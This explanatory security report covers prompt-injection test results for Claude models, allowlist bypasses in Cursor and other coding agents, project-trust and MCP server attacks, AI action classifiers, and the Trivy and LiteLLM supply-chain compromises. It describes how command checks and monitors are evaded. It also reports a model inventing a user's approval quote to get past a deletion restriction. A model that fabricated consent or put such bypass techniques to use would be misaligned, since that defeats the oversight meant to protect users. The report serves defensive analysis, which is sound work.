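Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, describes a test with 110 browser environments the models had not seen in training. Each contained an attack the agent was certain to encounter while doing its task. Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, then used them on newer models, with ten attempts per environment. A program checked whether each attack had succeeded. The agents ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can use a browser.

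Anthropic tested each model with and without auto mode. Auto mode uses a classifier to review the agent's actions and "probes" to check material the agent has just read for planted instructions.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments with at least one success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
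| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |

The probes always run in Cowork, so its users never get the version without safeguards. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that they all occurred in low-severity scenarios.

The zeros are good results, but they come from the model and its safeguards together. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* covered an earlier test in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In the September figures, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in seven environments with the safeguards off, which suggests that the model accounts for only part of the resistance to attack.

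Users may also not get the model they chose. When Fable 5.1's safety classifiers detect certain cybersecurity or biology content, an older model answers instead. Claude Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of the browser attempts but accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in roughly one in six of those attempts, compared with fewer than one in 100 when Fable 5.1 handled the whole session. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Anthropic had developed the attacks against Opus 4.8's immediate predecessor and the takeovers happened on particular kinds of content, but the safeguard still made the agent more vulnerable to these attacks.

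A test of this size can't show that the true rate is zero. If each environment counts as one trial, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit at about three in 110, or 2.7%, with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to attacks like those tested. The browser attacks were not adapted to the models in the table, and Anthropic warns that a model may resist a fixed set of known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

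The same system card shows how much an adaptive attacker can change the result. In a coding test, the security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each. With the probes on, 12.8% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic reasonably calls this test highly permissive, since real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact task. The test also left out auto mode's action classifier. Gray Swan's attacker did much worse against agents operating a computer through its screen, where only two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded.

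Anthropic's 2025 figures for the Chrome extension are not directly comparable with the September ones, because Anthropic used an attacker that tried and combined many known techniques, with 100 attempts per environment rather than ten. The Cloud Security Alliance still cites a rate of 11% for attacks that get past the model's guardrails. That rate is a poor guide to current models because it is well above every rate in the September browser test.

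Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. Comparisons between companies are harder. Gray Swan runs a benchmark of 1,804 attacks, built with the UK and US government AI institutes and model developers, that covers coding, tool use and screen control but has no separate browser category. Anthropic reports that on this benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against the strongest competitor, Gemini 3.7 Flash. For most other companies' models, the rate was between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's low rates therefore may not apply to another company's browser agent.

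None of these tests covers an attack like ShadowPrompt. They measure whether an agent follows instructions in a page or another tool result, which it has reason to distrust, whereas ShadowPrompt's instructions arrived in the user's own channel. The probes inspect what tools return, so they might never have examined the planted prompt. The action classifier has a similar limit. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the classifier compares each action with the user's original request, which the attacker's text would have replaced in this case. The model might still have refused an obviously criminal request, but "forward this email" is a normal one.

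### What the remedies cost

Anthropic's fix, which replaces a pattern with an exact address, takes the least work of any remedy and barely affects users. The company must now update the extension before moving the feature to another address. The remaining address also has to be secure, since a similar scripting flaw on claude.ai itself could make the extension vulnerable again. Anthropic could reduce that risk by limiting what the trusted page can request. A demonstration needs only a few fixed prompts, so the extension could store them and let the page choose one instead of accepting free text.

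OpenClaw's control page could have used the same kind of check, connecting only to gateways the owner had already approved. An owner who moved the gateway would have to confirm the new address once, which is a small inconvenience for protecting a token that gives control of the machine.

Users cannot change an extension's address list, but they can install the extension in a separate browser profile. Each profile has its own cookies, saved logins and extensions. If the agent's profile is logged in only to a travel site and a calendar, a hostile page opened in that profile cannot make the agent read the user's work email. A separate profile would also have protected the user's everyday browsing from ShadowPrompt, because the everyday profile would not have had the extension to receive the prompt.

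A separate browser profile makes an agent considerably less convenient, because much of the agent's appeal is that it can already use its owner's accounts. The user has to log in again, switch windows and move material between profiles, and will be tempted to add another account each time a task needs one. The profile offers little protection when a task needs the main email account, since the agent must then be logged in to the account most worth protecting. It also doesn't restrict a program like OpenClaw, which runs outside the browser. A separate profile could still have helped with the January flaw if the owner opened the control page only there, because a malicious link opened in another profile should have had no saved token to send.

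Asking for confirmation before sensitive actions protects accounts that the agent has to use. Claude in Chrome now approves actions automatically when its classifier considers them safe, though users can switch back to approving them by hand. Approving everything is slow, and people miss dangerous requests among frequent prompts, as happened in Anthropic's coding study. A better rule would require approval only for sending a message, making a payment, deleting data, or giving another program access to an account. Users could then no longer leave such tasks running unattended. Confirmation might have worked unusually well against ShadowPrompt, because a request to approve an email is suspicious when the user has not asked the agent to do anything.

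The user's confirmation has to go directly to the software, not through the model. While monitoring internal use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. Anthropic saw the model work around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, but a button that only the user can press would avoid this problem. The setting that requires the button also needs protection. In the OpenClaw case, the stolen token let an attacker change the rules for tools, which could include any rule that requires confirmation.

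Keeping a gateway off the public internet prevents strangers from directly trying stolen passwords on it or exploiting new flaws in it. The owner then needs another way to reach it from a phone, such as a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that makes a distant device part of the private network. Setting up a VPN takes some skill, and the owner can't reach the agent when the connection fails or when using someone else's device. Keeping the gateway private is still worth the inconvenience for a program that can run commands on its owner's computer.

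The two OpenClaw flaws show that a private gateway also needs its own defences, because the first worked through the owner's browser and the second through the local network. Giving each device its own expiring token would limit how long an intruder could stay and let the owner cut off one device without disconnecting the others, though the owner would have to log in more often. An owner who mainly uses the gateway to check on tasks from a phone could also give that phone a token that can read the agent's progress but cannot change its settings or start new work.

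## Pre-approved shell commands in Cursor and other coding agents

Someone who stole an OpenClaw token could change the rules for which tools the agent could use. Until a fix in January 2026, an attacker could change what an approved command would do in Cursor without changing the rules, and the developer who clicked "approve" saw an ordinary request.

### Why developers approve commands in advance

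A coding agent constantly searches files, checks a project's history and runs its tests, mostly with the same utilities that programmers use. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, which the security company Trail of Bits published in October 2025, explains that these utilities are fast and well tested, and that using them saves the agent's maker from writing replacements. Because agents run these commands so often, many products pre-approve them in an allowlist and let users add their own.

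Frequent prompts also cause approval fatigue, the loss of attention seen in Anthropic's coding study. In *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report that this fatigue at Cursor gets worse when a developer runs several agents at once and has to switch between their prompts. A permanent approval is an easy way to avoid those prompts.

According to Anthropic, choosing "don't ask again" in Claude Code is permanent for shell commands but lasts only until the end of the session for file edits. Shell commands therefore get the longer permission, even though their effects are harder to predict and often harder to undo.

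### What a command's name leaves out

Many allowlists recognise a command by its name or its first few words, but what the command does also depends on its arguments, the words after the name that specify what to act on and how. A utility for finding files may have an option to delete each file it finds or to start another program. *Agent Sandboxing*, published by Cursor, reports that when users approved even a seemingly harmless file-search command, they gave the agent more permission than Cursor wanted.

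Environment variables, which are named settings that a shell passes to every program it starts, can also change what a command does. For example, one variable can specify which program displays long output. If someone changes that variable, the same command starts a different program.

Finally, many commands take their instructions from files. For example, a test command runs the code in the project's test files. According to a UT Austin lecture on agent permissions, permission rules govern the agent's request to start a program, but not what the program does once it is running.

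### The built-in functions that Cursor let through

On January 14, 2026, *The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) described a flaw in Cursor that let an attacker exploit these surroundings. Pillar Security, where Lisichkin works, had reported the flaw to Cursor in August 2025. It is now tracked as CVE-2026-22708.

Cursor checked shell commands against the user's allowlist. A second check, on Cursor's servers, decided whether a request was really a command that would run a program. But a shell also has built-in functions, which it carries out without starting a separate program, and several of them change environment variables. Cursor's server marked these functions as safe, so they ran without a prompt even if the user's allowlist was empty.

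An attacker could exploit pre-approved shell commands through prompt injection, for example by planting instructions on a web page that the agent reads. The agent would first change some environment variables without the user seeing the change. It would then ask to run a common developer tool, and the changed variables would make that tool run the attacker's code.

The approval prompt displayed the command correctly but was misleading because the command no longer had its usual effect. Reading the prompt more carefully would not have helped. An investigator who later looked only at the approvals would find that the developer had approved a routine command.

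Lisichkin argues that allowlists made the attack worse, because a developer who had already approved the tool would not see even this prompt. That is true, but losing the prompt made little difference in this case, since the prompt gave the developer no reason to refuse. Pillar also found versions of the attack that needed no approved command, because some built-in functions could write to files or run code by themselves.

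Lisichkin credits the underlying technique to 2020 research on misusing environment variables. The technique had seemed of limited use because an attacker needed access to the victim's machine to set the variables, and someone with that access usually had easier options. A coding agent already has that access, and text from a stranger may be enough to make it set them.

Cursor acknowledged the report in August and in September called the problem a "systemic issue". The fix requires the user to approve any command that Cursor's server cannot classify. This is a better default, because Cursor previously allowed such commands without a prompt. Lisichkin warns that users with predictable allowlists are still at risk, and recommends isolating the agent's commands instead of listing the safe ones.

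MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), a record in the public CVE catalogue, lists Cursor versions before 2.3 as affected and rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10. The flaw affects people who let Cursor run commands automatically with an allowlist. CISA listed no known exploitation on the day of publication.

### An earlier flaw in reading the command

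Another Cursor flaw let unapproved commands run in normal surroundings because Cursor misread the command itself. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025), an advisory from another AI security company, explains that a shell can expand shorthand into a longer command before running it. Cursor checked the text before that expansion, so an attacker could hide a forbidden command inside an approved one and Cursor would recognise only the approved one.

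HiddenLayer reported the flaw to Cursor on July 29, 2025, and confirmed the fix on November 5. The flaw affected versions from 1.3.4 up to, but not including, 2.0. In version 1.3, Cursor had just fixed another way to nest a command inside an approved one, recorded in MITRE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025), but that fix did not block the form HiddenLayer found.

HiddenLayer rated the flaw it found 9.8 out of 10 and MITRE rated the other 7.2, but HiddenLayer used an older version of the rating system, so the difference is weak evidence of which flaw was worse.

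In a statement to HiddenLayer, Cursor described the allowlist as "best-effort, not a security boundary" and recommended its sandbox. Cursor had already told users in *Agent Security* in October 2025 that it did not consider the allowlist a security control. The warning was honest, but users who choose to limit commands to a list will reasonably expect other commands to need approval, so both flaws needed fixing even if Cursor never promised that the list would withstand an attack.

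Mistral Vibe, another coding agent, had the same environment-variable flaw. On September 11, 2026, eight months after Pillar's disclosure, HiddenLayer reported that Vibe's permission check ignored changes to environment variables made as part of a command. A second flaw, published the same day, let 31 automatically approved commands reach files anywhere on the computer, although the agent was supposed to stay within the project.

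### A survey of eleven open-source agents

In June 2026, Adversa AI published Ben Simon's *GuardFall* (2026), a broader test of command checks. Simon first found a weakness in Nous Research's Hermes, then examined ten other open-source agents. All ten could run shell commands by default and were among the most popular in May 2026, judged by GitHub stars and community activity. Together they had about 548,000 stars, though stars do not measure how many people use an agent.

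Ben Simon used five classes of test. Four disguised a dangerous command by changing its punctuation or spacing, making the shell construct its name, or encoding it. The shell would undo each disguise before running the command. The fifth class used ordinary utilities that become destructive with certain options. Ben Simon extracted each agent's checking code, if it had any, and ran the test commands through that code, then ran live tests with a language model.

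Ten agents were vulnerable in at least one configuration, but they had very different protections. The table counts each agent once.

| Protection | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the command's text with a list of dangerous patterns | Hermes, opencode, Goose | Hermes failed in all five classes; 16 of 16 test commands got past opencode and 22 of 23 past Goose |
| Splits the command into parts before comparing | Cline (optional setting), Roo Code | 2 of 13 got past Cline and 4 of 18 past Roo Code |
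| Relies on the user's approval | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once automatic approval is on |
| Runs commands in a container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | No protection for the computer once the user switches the container off |
| Works out how the shell will interpret the command | Continue | None of 21 ran without permission |

The headline figure of ten out of eleven therefore combines two kinds of failure. In five agents, Ben Simon defeated a check that was switched on. The other five were vulnerable only after someone had turned off the main protection, which is common on automated build servers because nobody is there to answer prompts. In Aider, that person might be the attacker, since a project's own settings file could turn on automatic testing.

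The live tests also depended on whether the model would run the commands. Ben Simon used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused direct requests to run destructive commands but often ran the same commands when they looked like a routine part of building a project. Newer models may refuse more often, but the command checks would still pass a disguised command if a model were tricked into issuing it.

Continue did better because it tries to parse commands as the shell will. It removes shell punctuation before looking for dangerous names, and it also checks nested commands. It asks the user when a command's result depends on a variable, or when one program's output goes to another that can execute it. It blocks a short list of highly destructive commands regardless of the user's settings. When it can't determine what a command will do, it treats the command as unsafe, much as Cursor has done since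 January.

Ben Simon acknowledges that some nested commands and unusual destructive options could still get through. The success is also limited to Continue's editor extension. In the command-line version, an automatic mode discards the requests for approval, and 18 of 24 attack commands ran or would have run. The other six were commands that Continue always blocks.

Continue also asks for approval of the many harmless commands that use variables, so a developer can expect several unnecessary prompts in a session. Ben Simon recognises that these prompts encourage people to turn on automatic approval. A stricter check can therefore leave users less safe if the extra prompts annoy them enough to turn the check off.

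Adversa AI is a security vendor and benefits from showing that popular agents are unsafe, but Ben Simon published the tests, so the agents' maintainers can run them and dispute the results. The survey did not cover closed-source products such as Cursor and Claude Code.

### The same mistakes in other products

Trail of Bits had already found a related weakness in three popular agents, which it did not name because their makers were still dealing with the reports. In each, a single request could run the researchers' code without the user's approval. Many of these systems start programs directly, without a shell, which stops most of the disguises in Ben Simon's tests. Trail of Bits instead chose the arguments passed to approved programs.

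One agent could run a project's tests without approval, and the test program had an option that started another program. A second agent blocked well-known dangerous options, but the researchers combined two approved commands whose options it had not restricted. In a third agent, the model could only fill in a search form, from which the agent built the command, but the search program treated part of the search text as an option.

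These results show that a checker can parse a shell command correctly and still not know that one of its options makes the program dangerous. Utilities can have hundreds of options, and later versions may add more. Trail of Bits considers a fixed form safer than a list of approved commands, as long as the agent clearly marks where the options end and the user's text begins. It considers isolation the strongest defence.

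Closed-source products have similar flaws, according to *Bad Vibes*, a talk by Ashkenazi and Tsukerman of Palo Alto Networks at the 2026 Black Hat Asia security conference. The two researchers made 26 reports of flaws in how 16 products checked commands. Claude Code and Amazon's Kiro had four reports each, Cursor had three, and Codex had one. These counts are a poor way to rank the products because they also depend on how long the researchers spent on each.

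A bug in Google's Gemini CLI caused the agent to check only the start of a command. After Google fixed this, the agent looked for every command in a request, but it still missed some ways of running code in PowerShell, a Windows shell, that PowerShell does not classify as commands. Cursor had made much the same mistake with built-in functions. Both products checked only one category of action when the shell also allowed others.

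Only seven of the 26 reports led to a CVE number, and five of those numbers were reserved but not yet public. None of the three reports about Cursor led to one. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman say that most large vendors repaired flaws quickly but were slow to assign numbers. So a short list of published flaws is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

### What someone approves by trusting a project

Besides approving single commands, users of many coding agents approve a whole project once, when they first open its folder. In May 2026, Adversa AI's *TrustFall* showed that a project could then start its own MCP servers on the user's computer. The servers had the user's full access and could act without the model calling a tool. Adversa AI found this in the command-line versions of Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

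Anthropic declined the report. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic said that anyone who trusts a folder consents to the project's full configuration, including these servers. The company does consider it a flaw if code runs before the user agrees. Miggo's *CVE-2025-59536* reproduces an Anthropic advisory about such a case, in which a bug in the trust dialog let a project's code run too early. Anthropic also writes in its documentation that users are "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval".

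Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic can decide where its security boundary lies, but objects that users don't know what they are agreeing to. Claude Code's dialog used to warn about MCP servers and offer to open the project without them. From version 2.1, it asked only whether the user had created or trusted the project. It said that Claude could read, edit and execute files there, but an MCP server could also reach files outside the project.

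Some of the other products give more detail in their dialogs. According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, Gemini lists the servers by name, Cursor mentions them in general terms, and Copilot does not mention them. All four products preselect the option to trust the project.

Cursor's *Agent Security* says that the desktop editor's project trust prompt is off by default because the restricted mode for untrusted projects disables the AI features. The company advises people to open untrusted projects in a basic text editor. That advice is safe, but people who follow it can't use the agent to check whether an unfamiliar project is dangerous.

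A second Adversa AI report, *SymJack* (2026), extended the dispute to approvals of individual commands. In its attack, the user approves what looks like copying a video within a project. The destination is a link to the agent's own settings, so the copy changes what the agent will run when it next starts. As in the Pillar case, the prompt shows the command's text but omits the information the user needs to judge it.

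According to Adversa AI, Google and OpenAI declined the report because the user had explicitly approved the action. Cursor closed it as a duplicate of an earlier report, which suggests it accepted that such links were a problem. xAI and GitHub had not replied. Anthropic rejected the report as out of scope, but a few weeks later changed Claude Code to give more warning about a copy's actual destination. The change was incomplete, because one new warning in Adversa AI's comparison still named the link instead of the file it pointed to.

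The vendors' argument relies on consent, but users can't consent to an effect they have no way of knowing about. The vendors are right that no dialog can protect someone who insists on running a malicious project. They could still list the servers or show a file's real destination without changing their security boundary, and Gemini's list and Anthropic's change suggest that both are practical.

The consent argument is weakest on automated build servers, which test each proposed change to a project. Anthropic confirms that Claude Code shows its trust dialog only in interactive sessions, so nobody reviews the project's settings when the agent starts on a build server. If the server also accepts changes from strangers, they can supply those settings. Adversa AI advises teams to run the agent only on changes that a person has reviewed.

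### Replacing the list with a reviewer

Anthropic and Cursor have since moved away from asking users to approve every command. Claude Code introduced auto mode on March 24, 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, Cursor retired its "Ask Every Time" setting for new users on May 22 and a week later made a similar system, Auto-review, its recommended default. People who still want a prompt for each command can use an empty allowlist, though before January's fix that setting did not stop the built-in functions.

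These systems address part of what an allowlist misses. Cursor's classifier can open a script before deciding whether the agent may run it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its classifier is instructed to judge an action by its real effect, taking into account the contents of any file that the agent wrote and is now trying to run.

The old allowlists still matter, however, because in Cursor, as in Claude Code, a listed command can run without reaching the classifier. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman add that allowlisted commands usually run outside the sandbox too, so one entry can bypass both protections. Users who switch to Auto-review should shorten their lists, starting with any command that can launch other programs. Many entries are no longer needed to avoid prompts, since Cursor can run the same commands in its sandbox without asking.

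The classifiers also make mistakes about consent. When Anthropic tested its classifier before launch, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions. With so few dangerous actions in the test, the true miss rate could be noticeably higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. It could, for example, treat a request to tidy up some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

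In *Run mode not respected*, a complaint on Cursor's forum, a user objected to a pre-ticked box in the approval prompt. Clicking "Run" for one command with the box ticked also switched the user's general setting to Auto-review. Cursor replied that Auto-review still checks risky commands, but agreed that the prompt wasn't clear enough about consent.

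## Security scanners and automated reviewers as trusted tools

Security scanners, like the classifiers in Claude Code and Cursor, are automated monitors. They check software for known flaws or malicious code before people use it. A scanner usually has standing trust because it runs on every change and nothing checks the scanner itself.

Monitors are valuable targets because they have to read whatever they check, which may include source code, commands and private messages, and they often hold credentials for many systems. People also assume nothing is wrong when a monitor raises no alert, so an attacker who controls one can steal data and hide the theft.

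A monitor can expose secrets even without an attacker. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that many agents use to reach their models, lets programs call more than 100 language models through one interface. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported a bug involving guardrails, the checks that customers can apply to requests. If a customer's own guardrail returned the whole request, the gateway could record API keys in plain text in its logs, where anyone allowed to read the logs could see them.

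Monitors fail in different ways that need different remedies. An attacker may take control of the monitor, the monitor may run as intended but reach the wrong conclusion, or it may raise a correct alarm that nobody acts on.

### The compromise of Trivy

Trivy is an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many teams run it in their build pipeline, the automated steps that test, package and publish their software.

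According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub automation in late February and stole a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed this on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On March 19, the attackers used still-valid credentials to publish a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. They also altered trivy-action and setup-trivy, two add-ons that teams use to run the scanner in GitHub pipelines.

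Pipelines often refer to an add-on by a version tag, a label that its owner can move to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags on trivy-action and all seven on setup-trivy, so a team that had chosen an old version months earlier would have run the malicious code without changing anything. That code collected credentials from the pipeline and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.

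Aqua Security says its team contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC, three hours after it began, but only part of the attack had ended by then. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) lists the malicious scanner as available for about three hours and trivy-action as exposed for about 12. The attackers also regained access and published two more malicious versions on March 22 on Docker Hub, a public store of ready-to-run software images. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned everyone who had downloaded version 0.69.4, either of the two later versions, or the image labelled "latest" between the evening of March 19 and early on March 23.

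Aqua Security removed the malicious versions, restored the tags and locked down the project's automated accounts and tokens. It told users to go back to version 0.69.2 or 0.69.3 and to replace every credential an affected pipeline could have reached. It also advised them to pin add-ons to a full commit hash, which would have prevented the silent change on March 19. GitHub had displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags, and Aqua Security warns that the badge is not a substitute for pinning.

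The number of victims is uncertain. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026), named after the group that security researchers suspect, draws on evidence from more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 "potentially exposed" pipelines. CloudSEK is a security vendor, and a potentially exposed pipeline may not have lost credentials.

Aqua Security reports no sign that the attack affected its commercial products. It builds them outside GitHub, with separate credentials, and adopts open-source Trivy code only after a delay and a security review, so the malicious release never reached them.

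### From the scanner to LiteLLM

On March 24, five days after the malicious Trivy release, someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. They were designed to steal cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets from the machines that installed them. A gateway is a good target because it usually holds its owner's keys for several AI companies.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the company believes the compromise came from Trivy, which it used to scan its own code. Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) describes three weaknesses that would have made this possible: all the steps in LiteLLM's pipeline shared one environment, the credentials for publishing releases were stored there as long-lived secrets, and the pipeline did not pin Trivy to a fixed version. A compromised scanner could therefore read the publishing credentials,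 which it didn't need for scanning.

Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, call this their "present understanding" and say that Google's Mandiant team was helping to confirm the source. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the same cause without qualification, but it may rest on the same evidence because PyPI worked with LiteLLM on the response. Trivy is still the most likely route, because the dates fit and the scanner had access to the right credentials.

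PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions. Many were probably automated, so the number of affected organisations should be much smaller. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were not pinned to a specific version and installed the newest one. LiteLLM's official Docker image pinned its dependencies, and the company says people using that image were unaffected.

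LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI measured two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI runs the registry, and according to its records the first complaint arrived 79 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM itself told anyone who had installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems.

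A company called FutureSearch was the first to report the malware to PyPI. On LiteLLM's GitHub page, the owner's account closed a public discussion of the malware as "not planned", and hundreds of bots filled it with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the maintainer's account. PyPI has its own button for reporting malware, which the attackers could not disable, and 13 people used it.

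LiteLLM replaced its credentials, paused releases and checked 20 earlier versions against their source code. On March 30 it announced a clean version, 1.83.0, built in a new pipeline that runs its steps in isolated environments.

### Three scanners on the same skills

A scanner that nobody has tampered with can still give misleading results, because each type of scanner examines only some of the evidence. On ClawHub, a public marketplace of skills for the agent OpenClaw, for example, some skills include programs as well as instructions, so the danger may be in the text or in the code. An early audit by Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, and the company later raised its count to 824 as the marketplace grew.

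*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) compared three scanners on the latest versions of 67,453 ClawHub skills, collected on May 31, 2026. ClawHub also uses an AI model to give each skill a final verdict, based on the scanners' results and other information, such as where the skill came from. The model rated 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) malicious.

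| Scanner | What it examines | Skills flagged | Flagged among the 206 malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Attached files, using about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services | 5,225 (7.7%) | 150 |
| Static analysis | Risky patterns in code and text | 4,434 (6.6%) | 26 |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Written instructions and the access a skill asks for | 32,856 (48.7%) | 14 |

Of the 35,600 skills that at least one of the three scanners flagged, all three flagged only 468. For any two scanners, both flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged.

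That last figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because SkillSpector flags about half of all skills and the other two flag fewer than one in 12. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis did, but even if it had flagged all of them, the overlap would have been only 13.5%. The comparison between VirusTotal and static analysis is more informative because they flag similar numbers of skills, and their overlap was 6.5%.

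The scanners missed different things. VirusTotal looks for known malware and bad reputations, so it can miss a skill whose files are harmless but whose instructions give an agent too much power. Static analysis can find a risky command but can't determine whether the skill needs it for a legitimate purpose. SkillSpector examines what a skill requests. It reported nothing for 192 of the 206 malicious skills, probably because the evidence against most of them was in attached code or in where the skills came from. None of the three fully observes what a skill does when it runs. Koc and colleagues consider sandbox runs the most accurate test, but expensive and hard to do for a whole marketplace.

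A SkillSpector flag indicates risk and does not mean that a skill is malicious. One skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer received the maximum risk score of 100, yet ClawHub judged it clean because it openly describes what it does. A remote control for Roku televisions, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer, was rated suspicious because it included ways to send commands that its description did not properly disclose.

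These results do not measure how accurate each scanner is. The final verdicts are automated, and people have not checked them all. VirusTotal's results also feed into the verdict, which may make VirusTotal look better at finding malicious skills than it is. Some skills rated malicious break ClawHub's rules without harming the person who installs them, such as one that promotes ways around websites' bot checks. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they were studying their employers' marketplace and scanner, although SkillSpector's low count among the malicious skills is unflattering.

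The study shows that two simple rules would work badly. Blocking every skill that any scanner flags would remove more than half the marketplace, while blocking only those flagged by at least two scanners would miss most of the malicious ones. The published counts imply that at most 34 of the 206 malicious skills had more than one flag, and 50 had none.

Adding a model to weigh the evidence, as ClawHub does, can help with such conflicts, but published research finds that models reviewing other models can be misled by what they read.

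### Why most alarms can be false

Even a scanner that is right about almost every skill can produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a marketplace has 100,000 skills, of which 300 are malicious, roughly the same share as in ClawHub's verdicts. Its scanner catches 95% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

- Among the 300 malicious skills, it flags 285 and misses 15.
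- Among the 99,700 harmless skills, it flags 1,994.

The scanner therefore raises 2,279 alarms, of which 1,994, or seven in eight, are false. Harmless skills outnumber malicious ones by more than 300 to one, so a small error rate on harmless skills produces more alarms than the malicious skills do.

If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, reviewers need 380 hours to find 285 malicious skills in the marketplace. Reviewers who keep seeing false alarms may start dismissing alarms without much thought, as people do with approval prompts.

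A scanner that caught every malicious skill would add only 15 real alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would help much more, because about 100 false alarms would remain and roughly three in four alarms would be real. Buyers comparing scanners should therefore ask how often each one flags harmless software, as well as how much malware it catches.

ClawHub's real figures show a similar problem. VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills, but the final verdict was malicious for only 150 of them, or about 3%. ClawHub rated another 3,228 suspicious, so the rest were not all false alarms, but a reviewer looking only for malicious skills would have had to check all 5,225.

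In the invented example, only 15 of the 97,721 skills without a flag are malicious, so a clean result is good evidence that an ordinary skill is not malicious. It is weaker evidence if the author designed the skill to pass the scan.

### When an alarm is right and nobody acts

Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces LiteLLM's second compromise of 2026 to May 27, when a file in a public repository exposed the master key to an internal platform for running agents. LiteLLM quickly removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but it never revoked the master key. An attacker used that key to enter the platform on October 10.

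The platform's agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's code, so the platform needed a GitHub login token. LiteLLM had given it an unrestricted token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation. The attacker took that token, gained control of every repository and then collected two engineers' tokens. The agents needed only a token limited to proposing changes, which would have been far less useful to the attacker.

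On October 21 the attacker used the stolen accounts to publish a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0. A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. That week, to publish fixes faster, the company had relaxed the rule so that one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker met this requirement by starting the release with one stolen account and approving it with another.

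*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The attacker was testing cloud credentials stolen from users within about four and a half hours of the release.

The Trivy team made a similar mistake when it replaced only some of its credentials on March 1. At OpenAI, staff let a run continue after the alert of June 27. In all three cases people knew about the problem, and in two they had started to fix it. A copied key works until someone revokes it, even if the exposed file is gone or the server has been rebuilt. So a team should keep the incident open until someone has tried the old credential and confirmed that it fails, as Cline now does.

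Delays of an hour or two also matter. In March, the malicious LiteLLM packages were available for 152 minutes, 72 of them after PyPI received the first report. PyPI took almost two hours after the first report to quarantine telnyx, another package compromised in the same campaign, even though the quarantine was automatic. The automatic system acts on reports from people PyPI trusts, so it depends on them noticing and reporting the problem.

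### What an independent monitor needs

A monitor is independent if the system it checks cannot control it and an attacker who compromises the monitor does not gain control of that system. Using a scanner from another company is not enough to ensure this, as LiteLLM's use of Trivy showed.

**Separate credentials.** A scanner usually needs to read code and report what it finds, so it should have its own login with only those permissions and no access to publishing credentials. Dholakia and Jaff also planned to replace LiteLLM's stored publishing credentials with ones that expire quickly. This makes a stolen credential less useful later, but a compromised scanner could still use one immediately if it ran in the same environment as the release.

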